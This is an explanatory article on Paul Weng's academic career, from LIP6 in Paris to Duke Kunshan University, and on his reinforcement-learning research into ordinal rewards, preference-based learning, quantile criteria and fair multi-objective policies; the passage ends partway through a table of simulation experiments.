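# Paul Weng's Career and Research, from LIP6 in Paris to Duke Kunshan University

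## Education, academic posts and the basic model behind the work

Paul Weng, a French-trained computer scientist, is an associate professor of electrical and computer engineering at Duke Kunshan University in China. He studies how machines can make good decisions over many steps. Most of his work is in reinforcement learning (RL), the branch of artificial intelligence in which an agent learns by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. RL usually assumes that someone has already given a numerical reward to each thing the agent might do. Weng has spent much of his career on problems where those numbers are hard to choose. In Paris he worked on rewards that people can rank but not measure, and in Guangzhou and Shanghai on fairness among several objectives. At Duke Kunshan he co-wrote a long survey of learning from human feedback.

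University profiles and the affiliations on Weng's papers are the best guide to his career. Some author databases mix his papers with those of a namesake who works in numerical analysis and epidemiology, so their paper and citation counts are useless here.

### Statistics, finance and Paris

Weng started out in statistics at ENSAI, France's national school of statistics and information analysis, in Bruz, just outside Rennes. He studied there from September 1996 to September 2000, according to his official CV, Duke Kunshan University's *Paul Weng*. The CV lists the degree as a master's, while a longer profile from the university lists it as a French engineer degree, which is a master's-level qualification.

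He then worked in London as a financial quantitative analyst, a job that generally involves building mathematical models for banks and funds. Neither the CV nor the profile gives the dates or the employer. The profile places the job before he joined academia, and the CV has a two-year gap after ENSAI, so he probably held it between 2000 and 2002. In September 2002 he began a one-year master's degree in AI in Paris. His doctorate, also in AI, ran from September 2003 to December 2006.

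Weng's CV lists both Paris degrees under Sorbonne Université, while his early papers use the name Université Pierre et Marie Curie (UPMC, or Paris 6). UPMC, the science university of central Paris, merged with Paris-Sorbonne University in 2018 to form Sorbonne Université, and people with older UPMC degrees now commonly use the new name. LIP6 kept its research unit number through the merger. *Quantile Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert and Weng, 2016) gives Hugo Gilbert's address as UPMC, LIP6, research unit 7606, and the laboratory has the same number under Sorbonne Université.

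LIP6 is the computer science laboratory that the university runs jointly with CNRS, the French national research organisation. In an undated presentation from its UPMC years, LIP6 reported 156 permanent researchers and 262 doctoral students and postdocs in 16 teams. One of its five departments dealt with decision-making, intelligent systems and operations research, and Weng belonged to that department's decision team. The team works on formal models and algorithms for choices that involve risk, several criteria or several people, according to LIP6's *Team : DECISION*, and Weng has worked on such problems ever since.

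Weng was an associate professor at UPMC by 2011, the first firm date for his faculty post. He gives this title in *Paul Weng*, a short biography on the lecture-video site VideoLectures that accompanies a conference talk from that year. The biography also describes his doctoral research, which dealt with qualitative decision-making, where the decision-maker has no numerical scale for outcomes. Much of the research consisted of axiomatisations, which are proofs that a given way of deciding follows from a few basic principles. The exact date of his appointment is missing from the record, but it was presumably after he finished his doctorate in December 2006.

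### Two joint institutes in China

Weng's next two employers were Chinese-foreign joint institutes, which are schools within a Chinese university that it sets up with a foreign university. The foreign partner typically helps shape the curriculum and supplies some of the teachers.

The first was the Joint Institute of Engineering of Sun Yat-sen University, in Guangzhou, and Carnegie Mellon University, in Pittsburgh. The CV gives his rank there as assistant professor, whereas he had been an associate professor in Paris. The lower title probably reflects different career ladders rather than a demotion. "Associate professor" is the usual English translation of *maître de conférences*, the permanent entry-level post at a French university, while an American-style institute normally starts people as assistant professors.

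*Qualitative Multi-Armed Bandits*, a 2015 conference paper by Szörényi, Busa-Fekete and colleagues, lists Weng at the Guangzhou institute and at a sister research institute in nearby Shunde, with a Carnegie Mellon e-mail address. Gilbert and Weng gave the same affiliation in November 2016, and *Multi-objective Bandits* (Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and colleagues) gave it again in June 2017. So he left Paris between 2011 and 2015 and was still publishing from Guangzhou in mid-2017. These dates could be off by some months, because printed affiliations can lag behind a move.

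He moved from Guangzhou to the University of Michigan–Shanghai Jiao Tong University Joint Institute (UM-SJTU), an engineering school in Shanghai, as an associate professor. His profiles give no starting date for this post either. The earliest firm date is autumn 2021, when he taught a graduate course there, but he almost certainly arrived earlier. His frequent co-author Umer Siddique records in *All News* starting a master's degree at the institute in September 2018, and in 2020 Weng, Siddique and Matthieu Zimmer published a paper on fairness at ICML, one of the main machine learning conferences.

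According to the syllabus for Weng's 2021 course at the UM-SJTU Joint Institute, *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, students studied Markov decision processes in the first week and standard learning algorithms for the next month. The second half covered inverse RL (inferring a reward function from behaviour), safe RL and problems with several agents. The applications were traffic lights, video games and robots. A final project counted for a quarter of the mark, and one of the course's four stated aims was practice in reading and presenting research papers.

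Weng also ran the Adaptive Autonomous Agent Lab in Shanghai. According to the UM-SJTU Joint Institute's *Research Labs*, the lab aimed to help build systems that support human decisions, such as recommender systems and search, and systems that decide by themselves, such as robots and automated traders. It described its research as being at the intersection of AI, decision theory, machine learning and operations research.

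The University of Michigan announced in January 2025, well after Weng had left, that it would end the Shanghai partnership. The teaching staff's pages are now at a new address on Shanghai Jiao Tong University's website, though at least one professor's entry in the university's *Faculty Directory* still lists the joint institute as his current employer. It is less clear what became of the Guangzhou institute, and Weng's own profiles do not record it.

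### Duke Kunshan

Duke University, in North Carolina, and Wuhan University founded Duke Kunshan University as a separate university with its own campus in Kunshan, a city west of Shanghai.

Duke University's official listing, *Paul Weng*, dates his associate professorship at Duke Kunshan from 2024, but his papers suggest that he changed jobs during 2023, or had at least agreed to by the end of that year. *Learning Rewards to Optimize Global Performance Metrics in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Qian, Weng and Tan, 2023), from March, still lists him at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023), from December, lists him at Duke Kunshan.

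The later date in the listing may mark the start of Weng's tenured appointment instead of his arrival. Duke Kunshan University's *DKU awards tenure and promotions to faculty members* covers seven professors and lists Weng as newly tenured. The announcement is undated but was online by January 2025. It also lists the physicist Kai Huang as a full professor, a rank that Duke University's *Kai Huang* dates from 2024, so a tenure decision in 2024 fits best. This is an inference, as no official page gives the day Weng started.

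In 2026 Weng also became an associate professor of the practice of interdisciplinary studies at Duke University, in a unit for Duke Kunshan staff. Huang has held similar Duke titles alongside his Kunshan post since 2020, so Weng's appointment looks like a routine extra affiliation rather than a move to North Carolina.

The university's profile also mentions undated visiting posts, apparently at Carnegie Mellon and the University of Nottingham's campus in Ningbo. He has taught courses including probability and statistics, modelling and prediction, and systems programming. He has also served as an area chair, a senior role in reviewing papers, at the AI conferences AAAI and ECAI.

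Weng has received public funding from the National Natural Science Foundation of China and its Shanghai counterpart, and corporate funding from Yahoo, Huawei and NetEase. The national foundation supported, for example, *Exploiting the Sign of the Advantage Function to Learn Deterministic Policies* (2019), which he wrote with Zimmer. They ran its experiments on Grid'5000, a French computing network, so he still had some ties to France after moving to China.

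Duke Kunshan mentions best-paper awards from MIWAI, an international AI conference, and ALA, a workshop on adaptive and learning agents, but does not name the winning papers. Siddique identifies the ALA winner as *Fair Deep Reinforcement Learning with Generalized Gini Welfare Functions*, which received the award in June 2023. The paper is credited to Guanbao Yu, Siddique and Weng in the reference list of *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026). The MIWAI paper remains unidentified.

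### States, actions and rewards

Nearly all of this research modifies some part of one model, the Markov decision process (MDP). Suppose a robot carries lunch trays from a hospital kitchen to a ward. At each step, the robot is in a state, defined by its location and whether it still has the tray, and it picks an action, such as turning left or handing over the tray. The action leads to a new state, but which one is uncertain because a door may be shut or a visitor may step in the way. The model therefore has a transition function, which gives the probability of each possible next state. Under the Markov property, this probability depends only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there.

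The last part of the model is the reward function, which gives a number to each action taken in each state. Weng's *From Preference-Based to Multiobjective Sequential Decision-Making* (2017) uses the usual notation, in which an MDP consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition function T and a reward function R. T(s, a, s′) is the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, and R(s, a) is the reward for that action.

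A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It can be deterministic, with one fixed action for each state, or randomised, with a probability for each action. To compare two policies we need a score for each, and the standard score comes in two stages. First, take a single run of the robot and add up its rewards, counting later ones for less:

R(s₀, a₁) + γ R(s₁, a₂) + γ² R(s₂, a₃) + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 on the first action counts as 10, on the second as 9, and on the third as 8.1. Discounting makes the agent prefer to get its rewards sooner and keeps the sum finite when the process never stops. Since chance plays a part, the same policy can produce many different runs, so we average their sums, weighted by how likely each run is. This average is the expected discounted sum of rewards, and an optimal policy makes it as large as possible.

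If we know all the probabilities and rewards, finding such a policy is a matter of calculation. The value of a state under the best policy, v(s), satisfies Bellman's equation:

v(s) = maxₐ [ R(s, a) + γ Σ T(s, a, s′) v(s′) ]

The optimal value of a state is the highest total, over the available actions, of the immediate reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state, with the sum running over all possible next states s′. A computer can start from a guess for v and apply the right-hand side repeatedly until the values barely change.

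Reinforcement learning is the harder case in which the agent knows neither the transition probabilities nor the rewards and has to find out by acting. It can estimate both first and then calculate the best actions, or it can learn directly which actions are best. Q-learning, the textbook method that Gilbert and Weng built on, learns directly. The agent stores an estimate for every pair of state and action. After each step, it shifts the old estimate part of the way towards the reward it received plus the discounted value of the best action in the new state. It usually takes the action that looks best so far, but occasionally tries a random one in case it has missed something better.

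A person has to choose the reward numbers, which the agent takes as given, and choices that look small can change what the agent does. For example, the tray robot might have two routes. The long corridor is safe and takes four actions, the last of which delivers lunch for a reward of 10. The shortcut takes two actions. Nine times in ten, the second delivers lunch for the same reward, but one time in ten the robot spills the tray and the second action is a clean-up with a negative reward. All other actions have a reward of 0, and γ is 0.9. The corridor's value is 0.9³ × 10, or 7.29. If the designer sets the clean-up reward at −5, the shortcut's value is 0.9 × (0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 5), or 7.65, and the robot takes the shortcut. If the designer sets it at −20, the shortcut's value drops to 6.3 and the robot takes the corridor.

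Both designers rank delivering lunch above doing nothing, and doing nothing above a spill. They differ only on how bad a spill is, and it is not obvious how either would defend −5 or −20. The result also depends on the discount factor. At γ = 0.99, the corridor scores higher even with the milder penalty, at about 9.7 to 8.4.

Another difficulty for designers, as Qian and colleagues point out, is that the reward function both defines the behaviour they want and guides the agent while it learns. A single reward at the end is easy to specify, but the agent may take unacceptably long to find it. Frequent small rewards along the way speed up learning, but they can teach the agent to do something the designer never intended.

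Sometimes there is no sensible number to choose. In a medical example from Weng's 2017 paper, a doctor would have to put a patient's well-being and possible death on the same numerical scale before an MDP could recommend a treatment for a life-threatening illness.

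## Paris: making decisions when rewards have no numerical values

### Choosing without numbers

In his doctoral research on qualitative decision-making, Weng described uncertainty with possibility theory, which ranks each outcome on a scale from impossible to fully possible. A doctor might consider recovery fully possible and a severe side effect slightly possible, without knowing whether the risk of the side effect is 3% or 5%. Unlike probabilities, the levels do not have to add up to 1, but at least one outcome must be fully possible.

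Expected utility, the standard rule for risky choices, multiplies each outcome's probability by its utility and adds up the results. We cannot multiply or add levels that are only ranked, but we can take the higher or lower of two levels. An optimistic rule takes the lower of each outcome's possibility and utility, and scores the decision by the highest result. A decision therefore gets a top score if one excellent outcome is fully possible. The pessimistic rule gives a top score only if every outcome short of the best is impossible. Giang and Shenoy (2013), in *A Comparison of Axiomatic Approaches to Qualitative Decision Making Using Possibility Theory*, unified the two rules by treating each outcome as a gamble between the best and worst outcomes.

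Weng (2012), in *Qualitative Decision Making Under Possibilistic Uncertainty*, derived the unified rule from four axioms:

- The decision-maker can rank all gambles consistently.
- Two gambles between the best and worst outcomes are equally good only if their possibility levels are identical.
- Replacing part of a gamble with something at least as good never makes the whole worse.
- If one gamble ranks between two others, some mixture of those two is exactly as good as it.

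The same axioms lead to expected utility when the uncertainty is probabilistic, so the rule has much the same justification as expected utility.

It is also much coarser. Taking the higher of two equal levels gives the same level, so ten fully possible ways to fail count the same as one, and many decisions end up tied. Weng therefore redefined how possibilistic gambles combine, which gave a rule with fewer ties.

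He then looked for what the rules have in common. Weng (2012), in *Axiomatic Foundations for a Class of Generalized Expected Utility*, replaced addition and multiplication with two general operations, ⊕ and ⊗, that form a semiring. This means that they obey some of the familiar laws of arithmetic, including the distributive law. Ordinary expected utility uses + and ×, the possibilistic rule uses maximum and minimum, and other theories of uncertainty use other pairs. (The dates of all three papers are those of online copies. Giang and Shenoy's is from 2001, and Weng presented his at the UAI conference in 2005 and 2006, while he was a doctoral student.)

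Perny, Spanjaard and Weng (2005), in *Algebraic Markov Decision Processes*, extended this approach to decisions over many steps. Patrice Perny and Olivier Spanjaard are decision theorists who have both worked at LIP6. In their model with Weng, rewards take values in one semiring and uncertainty is measured in another. Ordinary MDPs and MDPs with possibility levels are both special cases.

Backward induction is the usual way to solve an MDP with a fixed number of steps. It starts at the last step and works back to the first, keeping only the best continuation from each state. This works only if a discarded continuation could never have been part of a better plan, and two properties guarantee that.

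One is the distributive law, which lets us combine the possible continuations first and include the earlier step afterwards. Maximum and minimum satisfy this law. For example, min(3, max(2, 5)) and max(min(3, 2), min(3, 5)) are both 3. The law fails if we replace maximum with addition, since min(3, 2 + 5) is 3 but min(3, 2) + min(3, 5) is 5.

The other property is the third axiom above, that improving a part never harms the whole. For decisions made over time, this means that if one continuation is better than another when we reach a state, it was also better when we planned ahead. Under these conditions, a version of Bellman's equation still holds, and a computer can solve it by repeated updating. When preferences are partial, some policies can't be compared, and the result may be a set of undominated policies instead of a single best one.

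Szepesvári and Littman had already generalised Bellman's equation in 1996 by replacing its expectation and maximum with other operations, in what they called generalized Markov decision processes. The 2005 paper went further by changing how rewards and uncertainty are measured. Weng and Spanjaard (2017) later studied rewards that are functions, which the agent applies one after another, and again identified conditions under which dynamic programming works.

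### The same ranking, a different best policy

Possibility theory is a poor fit for many MDPs because their transition probabilities are often easy to estimate from data, while their rewards are hard to specify. In *Markov Decision Processes with Ordinal Rewards*, Weng (2011) therefore kept the probabilities and dropped only the numerical values of the rewards. The designer ranks the rewards from best to worst and identifies which one is neutral.

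He showed why this matters with an example that has only two states. In state 1, the agent can choose action a, which gives a small reward and leaves it in state 1, or action b, which gives a big reward but moves it to state 2 half the time. State 2 has one action, which gives no reward and leads back to state 1. The discount factor is 0.5.

| Big, small and no reward | Always choose a | Always choose b | Best action |
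|---|---:|---:|---|
| 2, 1, 0 | 2 | 3.2 | b |
| 10, 9, 0 | 18 | 16 | a |

The values are for an agent starting in state 1. Both sets of numbers respect the same ranking, but the best policy is different for each. Choosing b is better only when the big reward is worth more than 1.25 times the small one, and a designer who knows only the ranking cannot tell whether it is.

The difficulty disappears if all the non-zero rewards are the same, as when a robot gets a reward for reaching its goal and nothing otherwise. Changing that reward from 1 to 100 multiplies every policy's value by 100, which doesn't change how the policies rank.

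### Counting rewards against a reference point

As a remedy, Weng first counts how often a policy is expected to produce each reward, with the usual discount for later steps, instead of adding the rewards up. In the example, always choosing b gives 1.6 big rewards and 0.4 steps with none, while always choosing a gives 2 small rewards.

If one policy gives at least as many rewards at or above every level as another, it is at least as good whatever numbers we assign to the levels. This rule can't rank a and b, because b gives more big rewards but a gives more rewards that are small or better. We could also compare the number of top rewards first and use the rest only to break ties, but then a single top reward would outweigh a hundred second-best ones.

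Weng instead asked what a reasonable comparison of counts should satisfy, and gave five axioms:

1. We can compare any two sets of counts, and the comparisons are consistent.
2. Adding the same reward to both sides does not change which is better.
3. Any advantage, however small, outweighs any other difference if we repeat it often enough.
4. A higher-ranked reward is at least as good as a lower-ranked one.
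5. Adding a neutral reward makes no difference.

The first three assumptions already imply that each reward has a numerical value and that these values should be added. So anyone who accepts them is committed to some numerical reward function, even without knowing which one. Users of ordinary MDPs also make these assumptions, usually without stating them.

The user supplies the missing information through a reference point, which is another set of counts. When all rewards are neutral or better, Weng's criterion ranks policies by the chance that a reward drawn at random from the policy's run is at least as good as one drawn at random from the reference. The criterion can also be written using numerical values for the rewards, where the gap between one reward and the next one down is the number of times the higher reward occurs in the reference. Any standard MDP method can then find the best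 policy.

The reference point can be a single reward level, a probability distribution over rewards, a past run or an existing policy. A single level is easy to choose but doesn't tell policies apart well, because it amounts to a reward function with only one non-zero value. A run or a policy is more informative, but the user has to know the starting state. Weng suggested using an acceptable path as the reference point for a robot crossing dangerous ground, where the rewards are risk levels. For a strategy game, he suggested the recorded games of a good human player.

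This still requires a lot from the user. In the two-state example, b is best if the reference contains more than one big reward for every four small ones, and otherwise a is at least as good. If the reference is "always choose a", a wins by 4 to 3.2, and if it is "always choose b", b wins by 2.56 to 0. Each policy is best when it is the reference, so the user still has to make an arbitrary choice. That choice may be easier to discuss than numerical rewards, because people can often point to a good run when they cannot defend a number. The paper has no experiment to test whether they do this well.

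Weng also considered doing without a reference point and comparing policies directly with each other, but this can produce cycles. Suppose that there are five reward levels, with 1 the best, and three runs of 100 rewards each:

- X has 51 rewards at level 2 and 49 at level 5.
- Y has 100 rewards at level 3.
- Z has 49 rewards at level 1 and 51 at level 4.

A reward drawn at random from X beats one from Y 51% of the time, and one from Y beats one from Z 51% of the time. But one from Z beats one from X about 74% of the time, so no run is best.

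### Asking a tutor

Another way to get the missing information is to ask for it only when it matters. In *Interactive Value Iteration for Markov Decision Processes with Unknown Rewards* (2013), Weng and Bruno Zanuttini, who was at the GREYC laboratory in Caen, added such questions to value iteration, the standard method of applying Bellman's equation repeatedly. Their algorithm assumes that a tutor, a person who knows what the agent should achieve, is available to compare bundles of rewards.

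The algorithm starts with only the ranking. It can set the worst reward to 0 and the best to 1 without loss of generality, so only the values in between are unknown. Whenever it has to choose between two actions, it first checks whether the counts are enough to decide. If not, it uses linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to check whether one action is at least as good under every reward function that is still possible. It asks the tutor only if that fails too. For example, it might ask whether one reward of level 1 and one of level 3 are together at least as good as two of level 2.

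Each answer gives a linear inequality that the reward function must satisfy. The possible reward functions form a polytope, a shape with flat faces, and each answer cuts off part of it. The smaller the polytope, the more comparisons the algorithm can settle by itself.

In the two-state example, the only unknown is the value of the small reward, which lies between 0 and 1. At the first update, a big reward plainly beats a small one. At the second, the tutor must compare a bundle of one small and 0.5 big rewards with a bundle of 1.25 big rewards and 0.25 empty steps. If the tutor prefers the second bundle, the small reward is worth at most 0.75, which settles every later comparison in favour of b. If the tutor prefers the first, the small reward is worth at least 0.75, and the next query tests whether its value is above 0.8.

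Weng and Zanuttini proved that the number of queries grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the problem, but a person can still face a lot of questions. In *Reducing the Number of Queries in Interactive Value Iteration* (2015), Gilbert, Spanjaard and colleagues re-ran the original algorithm on random MDPs with five actions and ten reward levels. The worst and best rewards were fixed, so only eight values were unknown, yet the algorithm needed about 80 queries with 100 states and 120 with 300 states.

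Paolo Viappiani, Weng and two co-authors made three changes. The improved algorithm works out all the options before asking anything, since a third action may beat both of the actions it could not rank. It then asks the most informative query first. One way to find that query is to sample 5,000 possible reward functions and choose the query that splits them most evenly. The algorithm also allows small errors in early rounds, when the values are still rough. Together, these changes cut the number of queries from 120 to about 40.

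They also tried two more realistic problems: allocating servers as demand changes, and deciding when to prompt a person with dementia who is washing their hands. In the handwashing problem, more intrusive prompts work better but are penalized more. The table shows the average number of queries as Gilbert and colleagues added each change.

| Problem | Original | Wait before asking | Choose the best query | Tolerate early errors |
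|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Server allocation | 188.65 | 108.9 | 86.9 | 66.3 |
| Handwashing prompts | 169.85 | 114.7 | 77.85 | 71.2 |

Answering around 70 questions is feasible for an expert designing an important system, but it is a lot for an ordinary user. The authors argue that comparing bundles is much easier than giving numbers. This is plausible for bundles of two or three whole rewards, but less so for 1.25 of one and 0.25 of another, and the experiments did not test it on people. Alizadeh, Chevaleyre and Lévy instead computed a set of candidate policies without interrupting the user with questions.

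### Racing with noisy preferences

A real tutor also makes mistakes, so in 2013 Weng and two colleagues adapted Q-learning to tutors who answer correctly only with a certain probability. His colleagues were Róbert Busa-Fekete and Eyke Hüllermeier, machine learning researchers then at the University of Marburg in Germany. Hüllermeier later co-wrote the survey on human feedback with Weng.

In the same year, the three of them, with Balázs Szörényi and Weiwei Cheng, published *Top-k Selection Based on Adaptive Sampling of Noisy Preferences*. The task is to pick the best k options from a larger set when the only information is the result of repeated pairwise comparisons, which vary by chance. Comparing every pair equally often would waste effort on pairs with an obvious winner. A racing algorithm saves comparisons by settling the easy cases early:

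1. Compare each pair of options once, counting 1 for a win, 0 for a loss and 0.5 for a tie.
2. Work out a confidence interval for each pair's true win rate. The interval shrinks as results accumulate.
3. Use the intervals to find the highest and lowest score that each option could still have. Under one of the scoring rules, an option's score is the number of rivals that it beats more than half the time.
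4. Select an option once enough rivals can no longer catch it. With ten options and k = 3, that means seven rivals. Drop an option once three rivals are certain to finish ahead.
5. Repeat the comparisons that could still change the result, until the algorithm has selected k options or used up its budget.

Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on how far an average can stray by chance, gives a rough estimate of the savings. If we accept a 0.1% risk of error for each interval, an option that wins 70% of its comparisons against a rival is clearly ahead after 96 of them, while one that wins 55% needs more than 1,500. A race can therefore stop sampling the first pair early and sample the second pair more.

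The same five authors used racing to train agents in *Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (*Machine Learning*, 2014). The options are policies, and a comparison means running each policy once and judging which run went better. An evolutionary search generates a batch of policies, the race selects the best few, and the search generates the next batch from around them. The search depends only on which policies did best, so nobody has to supply a reward function.

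One test case was a simulated cancer treatment in which the policy sets a monthly drug dose. A higher dose shrinks the tumour but is more toxic. A run in which the patient survives is better than one in which the patient dies. If the patient survives in both runs, one is better only if it does at least as well on both tumour size and toxicity. Otherwise the runs are incomparable, and the algorithm treats them as a tie. This way, nobody has to decide how many units of toxicity a smaller tumour is worth.

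Pairwise comparison again allows the cycles that Weng had rejected in 2011. In the 2014 paper, cycles are permitted and the goal is to find the Smith set, the smallest group of policies in which every member beats every policy outside it. In the example above, the Smith set contains X, Y and Z. That is a reasonable answer to an ambiguous question, but someone who has to deploy one policy still needs a way to choose among them.

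Weng also worked on how to choose among policies when preferences form a cycle. In 2015, according to LIP6's *VIAPPIANI Paolo*, he published a paper with Gilbert, Spanjaard and Viappiani on MDPs with skew-symmetric bilinear utility. This model scores how strongly a person prefers one outcome to another, then averages the scores over the possible outcomes of two policies. It allows cycles, but a random mixture of policies can still be unbeatable, like random play in rock, paper, scissors.

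### Quantiles and Hugo Gilbert's thesis

Quantiles also need only a ranking, and they do not produce cycles. Suppose the tray robot's possible outcomes, from worst to best, are a spill, a late delivery and an on-time delivery. A fast policy has probabilities of 10%, 30% and 60% for these outcomes, and a careful one has 0%, 60% and 40%. We cannot average the outcomes, but we can compare the policies' medians. The median is an on-time delivery for the fast policy and a late delivery for the careful one. At the 5% quantile, the fast policy gives a spill and the careful one a late delivery. The user has to choose the quantile level based on how cautious the robot should be.

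Szörényi, Busa-Fekete, Weng and Hüllermeier applied this in 2015 to bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with uncertain results. MDPs are harder because backward induction does not work directly on quantiles. Choosing the best median at each later state may not give the best median for the whole plan. *Beyond Average Return in Markov Decision Processes* later proved that, in the undiscounted setting, dynamic programming can exactly optimise only generalised means, a family that includes the average but not the median.

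There is a way round this. Pick an outcome as a threshold and give the agent a reward of 1 if the run ends at or above it, and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is then the probability of reaching the threshold, which standard methods can maximise. If the best achievable probability is above 50%, a median at least that good is possible, and we can try a higher threshold. With a thousand ranked outcomes, about ten such problems are enough to find the best median. Gilbert, Weng and Xu used this idea for MDPs with known probabilities in 2017. In their 2016 paper, Gilbert and Weng had already dealt with the case where the agent has to learn by trial and error. Their agent adjusts the threshold slowly while Q-learning improves the policy more quickly, and they tested it on a simple model of the quiz show *Who Wants to Be a Millionaire?*

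If the outcome depends on the whole run instead of the final state, the agent must also track what it has collected so far. In *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025) developed a general theory for agents that keep this running total, and identified the conditions under which dynamic programming can then optimise a given criterion.

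Like the possibilistic rules of Weng's doctorate, quantiles ignore much of the available information. A policy that spills the tray 45% of the time and otherwise delivers on time has the same median as the fast policy, which spills it only 10% of the time. A lower quantile would distinguish these two policies, but any single quantile will miss some differences that people care about.

Hugo Gilbert brought several of these lines of work together in his doctoral thesis, *Oracle-based Algorithms for Optimizing Sophisticated Decision Criteria*, which he defended at UPMC on 11 December 2017. Spanjaard directed the thesis, and Viappiani and Weng, who was by then at Sun Yat-sen University, co-supervised it. Gilbert (2017) devoted one chapter to skew-symmetric bilinear utility, another to quantiles and interactive value iteration, and the final one to finding fair solutions when decisions affect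 several people.

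## Guangzhou and Shanghai: fairness among several objectives

### From unknown rewards to several objectives

An agent may have to save both time and fuel, or serve several people at once. Multi-objective reinforcement learning gives it a separate reward for each goal or person. Weng had worked on such problems in Paris since 2010, at first with Perny. In his 2016 conference paper *From Preference-Based to Multiobjective Sequential Decision-Making*, he showed how to turn a problem with unknown reward values into a multi-objective one.

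In the simplest case, the designer can rank the rewards. The two-state example from his 2011 paper has three reward levels (none, small and big). The agent keeps separate discounted counts of all steps, steps with at least a small reward, and steps with a big reward, instead of a single total. Always choosing action a gives counts of 2, 2 and 0, while always choosing action b gives 2, 1.6 and 1.6.

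Each count is now an objective. A policy's ordinary value is a weighted sum of the counts, and the weights on the last two are the unknown gaps between one reward level and the next. The ranking alone still doesn't determine whether a or b is better. Both are Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well on every objective and better on at least one. But the designer can now use existing methods for multi-objective problems.

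One such method finds the best achievable result on each objective, then picks the policy whose largest shortfall from those results is smallest. In the example, a falls 1.6 short on big rewards and b falls 0.4 short on rewards that are small or better, so the method picks b. An agent that randomises at the start, following b with probability 80% and a otherwise, does better still and is never more than 0.32 short. Weng proved that this method also minimises the most the agent could lose from the designer not knowing the true reward values.

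The rewriting assumes that rewards add up over a run, that policies should be compared by their averages, and that each reward depends only on the current state and action. Weng acknowledged that the last assumption may fail in practice. The designer must also know the order of the rewards. If they can only rank whole runs, such as a robot's routes, linear algebra gives a similar result. This requires as many ranked runs as there are reward levels, and no run's reward counts may be a linear combination of the others'.

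### A score that favours the worst-off

When the objectives are the interests of different people, the usual approach is to add up everyone's utility, meaning the total reward that each person gets. This can sacrifice one person for the sake of the rest. Weng and his colleagues mostly use the generalized Gini welfare function instead, which John Weymark axiomatised in 1981. It sorts the utilities of D people from lowest to highest and takes a weighted sum:

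G(u) = w₁u₍₁₎ + w₂u₍₂₎ + … + w_D u₍D₎, with w₁ > w₂ > … > w_D > 0

Here u₍₁₎ is the lowest utility, which gets the largest weight. Suppose there are two people, Ann and Ben, and the weights are 0.75 and 0.25.

| Ann, Ben | Total | Gini score |
|---|---:|---:|
| 10, 2 | 12 | 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 10 = 4 |
| 9, 3 | 12 | 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 9 = 4.5 |
| 5, 5 | 10 | 0.75 × 5 + 0.25 × 5 = 5 |

The equal outcome wins even though its total is lower. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, chose this function because it has three properties that they require of a fair solution:

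- **Efficiency:** making someone better off without hurting anyone else raises the score.
- **Impartiality:** swapping Ann's and Ben's utilities leaves the score unchanged.
- **Equity:** moving utility from a better-off person to a worse-off one raises the score, as in the step from (10, 2) to (9, 3), provided that the transfer is smaller than the gap between them.

Equal weights would give the plain average, which ignores inequality. Putting all the weight on the worst-off person would make (10, 2) and (2, 2) equally good, even though the first person is better off in (10, 2) and the second is no worse off.

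Weng had used the function before. In 2013 he, Perny and Włodzimierz Ogryczak solved the fair version of an MDP by linear programming, which works only if the transition probabilities and rewards are known. The 2017 paper on multi-objective bandits, which he wrote in Guangzhou with Busa-Fekete, Szörényi and Shie Mannor, covered an agent that has to learn, but only in a setting where the state doesn't change. In *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Weng argued for building such functions into deep RL, which uses neural networks to handle large problems. His examples were decision support for ecological conservation and controllers in smart cities.

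### Learning a fair policy

The 2020 paper carried out that plan. Siddique was then a master's student, and Zimmer had finished a doctorate at the University of Lorraine in 2018.

An ordinary MDP always has a deterministic optimal policy, but a fair agent may need to randomise. Suppose one policy gives Ann 10 and Ben 2, and another does the reverse. Each policy scores 4. If the agent tosses a coin to choose between them, Ann and Ben can each expect 6, and the score is also 6, which is better than giving them 5 each for certain. Siddique and colleagues proved that a fixed probability for each action in each state is always enough.

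The score applies to expected utilities, so a coin toss counts as fair even though either result gives one person 10 and the other 2. This is reasonable if the agent serves the same people many times, but harder to defend for a single run.

Fairness also violates the condition that made backward induction work in Weng's earlier research. Suppose that Ann gets 4 and Ben gets nothing in the first step. In the second, the agent can give them 3 each or give Ben 5 and Ann nothing. Without discounting, Ann and Ben's totals are (7, 3), which scores 4, or (4, 5), which scores 4.25, so the agent should plan to give Ben 5. But if it considers only future rewards when it reaches the second step, (3, 3) scores 3 and (0, 5) scores 1.25, so it switches to giving them 3 each.

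The authors proved that this dependence on the starting point disappears if the agent maximises average reward per step over an unlimited time, at least in MDPs where it can get from any lasting state to any other. Most deep RL algorithms use discounted rewards, so the authors also bounded how much average-reward fairness an agent can lose by learning with a discount factor γ. The bound shrinks to zero as γ approaches 1, and is larger for policies that take longer to settle into their long-run behaviour. With only one objective, it is a new result for ordinary RL and needs weaker assumptions than a 2001 bound by Sham Kakade.

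They then adapted three standard algorithms. One of them, DQN, is a form of Q-learning that uses a neural network to estimate the value of each action. The fair version estimates a separate value for each person and picks the action with the best Gini score. It has two weaknesses: its policy is deterministic, and it averages the scores of possible outcomes instead of scoring the average outcome. If chance decides whether Ann or Ben gets the 10, this version scores the situation 4 instead of the correct 6.

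The other two, A2C and PPO, are policy-gradient methods, which adjust the probabilities of actions directly. The fair versions estimate how well each person is doing under the current policy, rank them, and give the worst-off person the largest weight in the next adjustment. As the policy improves, someone else may become the worst-off and receive the largest weight instead. These methods optimise the intended score and can learn to randomise.

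| Simulation | Parties | What the agent controls | Runs averaged |
|---|---|---|---:|
| Conservation | 2 species: sea otters and the abalone they eat | Measures such as introducing otters or stopping poachers | 50 |
| Traffic | 4 directions at one junction | Which lanes get a green light | 50 |
| Data centre | 16 computers on a shared network | Each computer's bandwidth | 20 |

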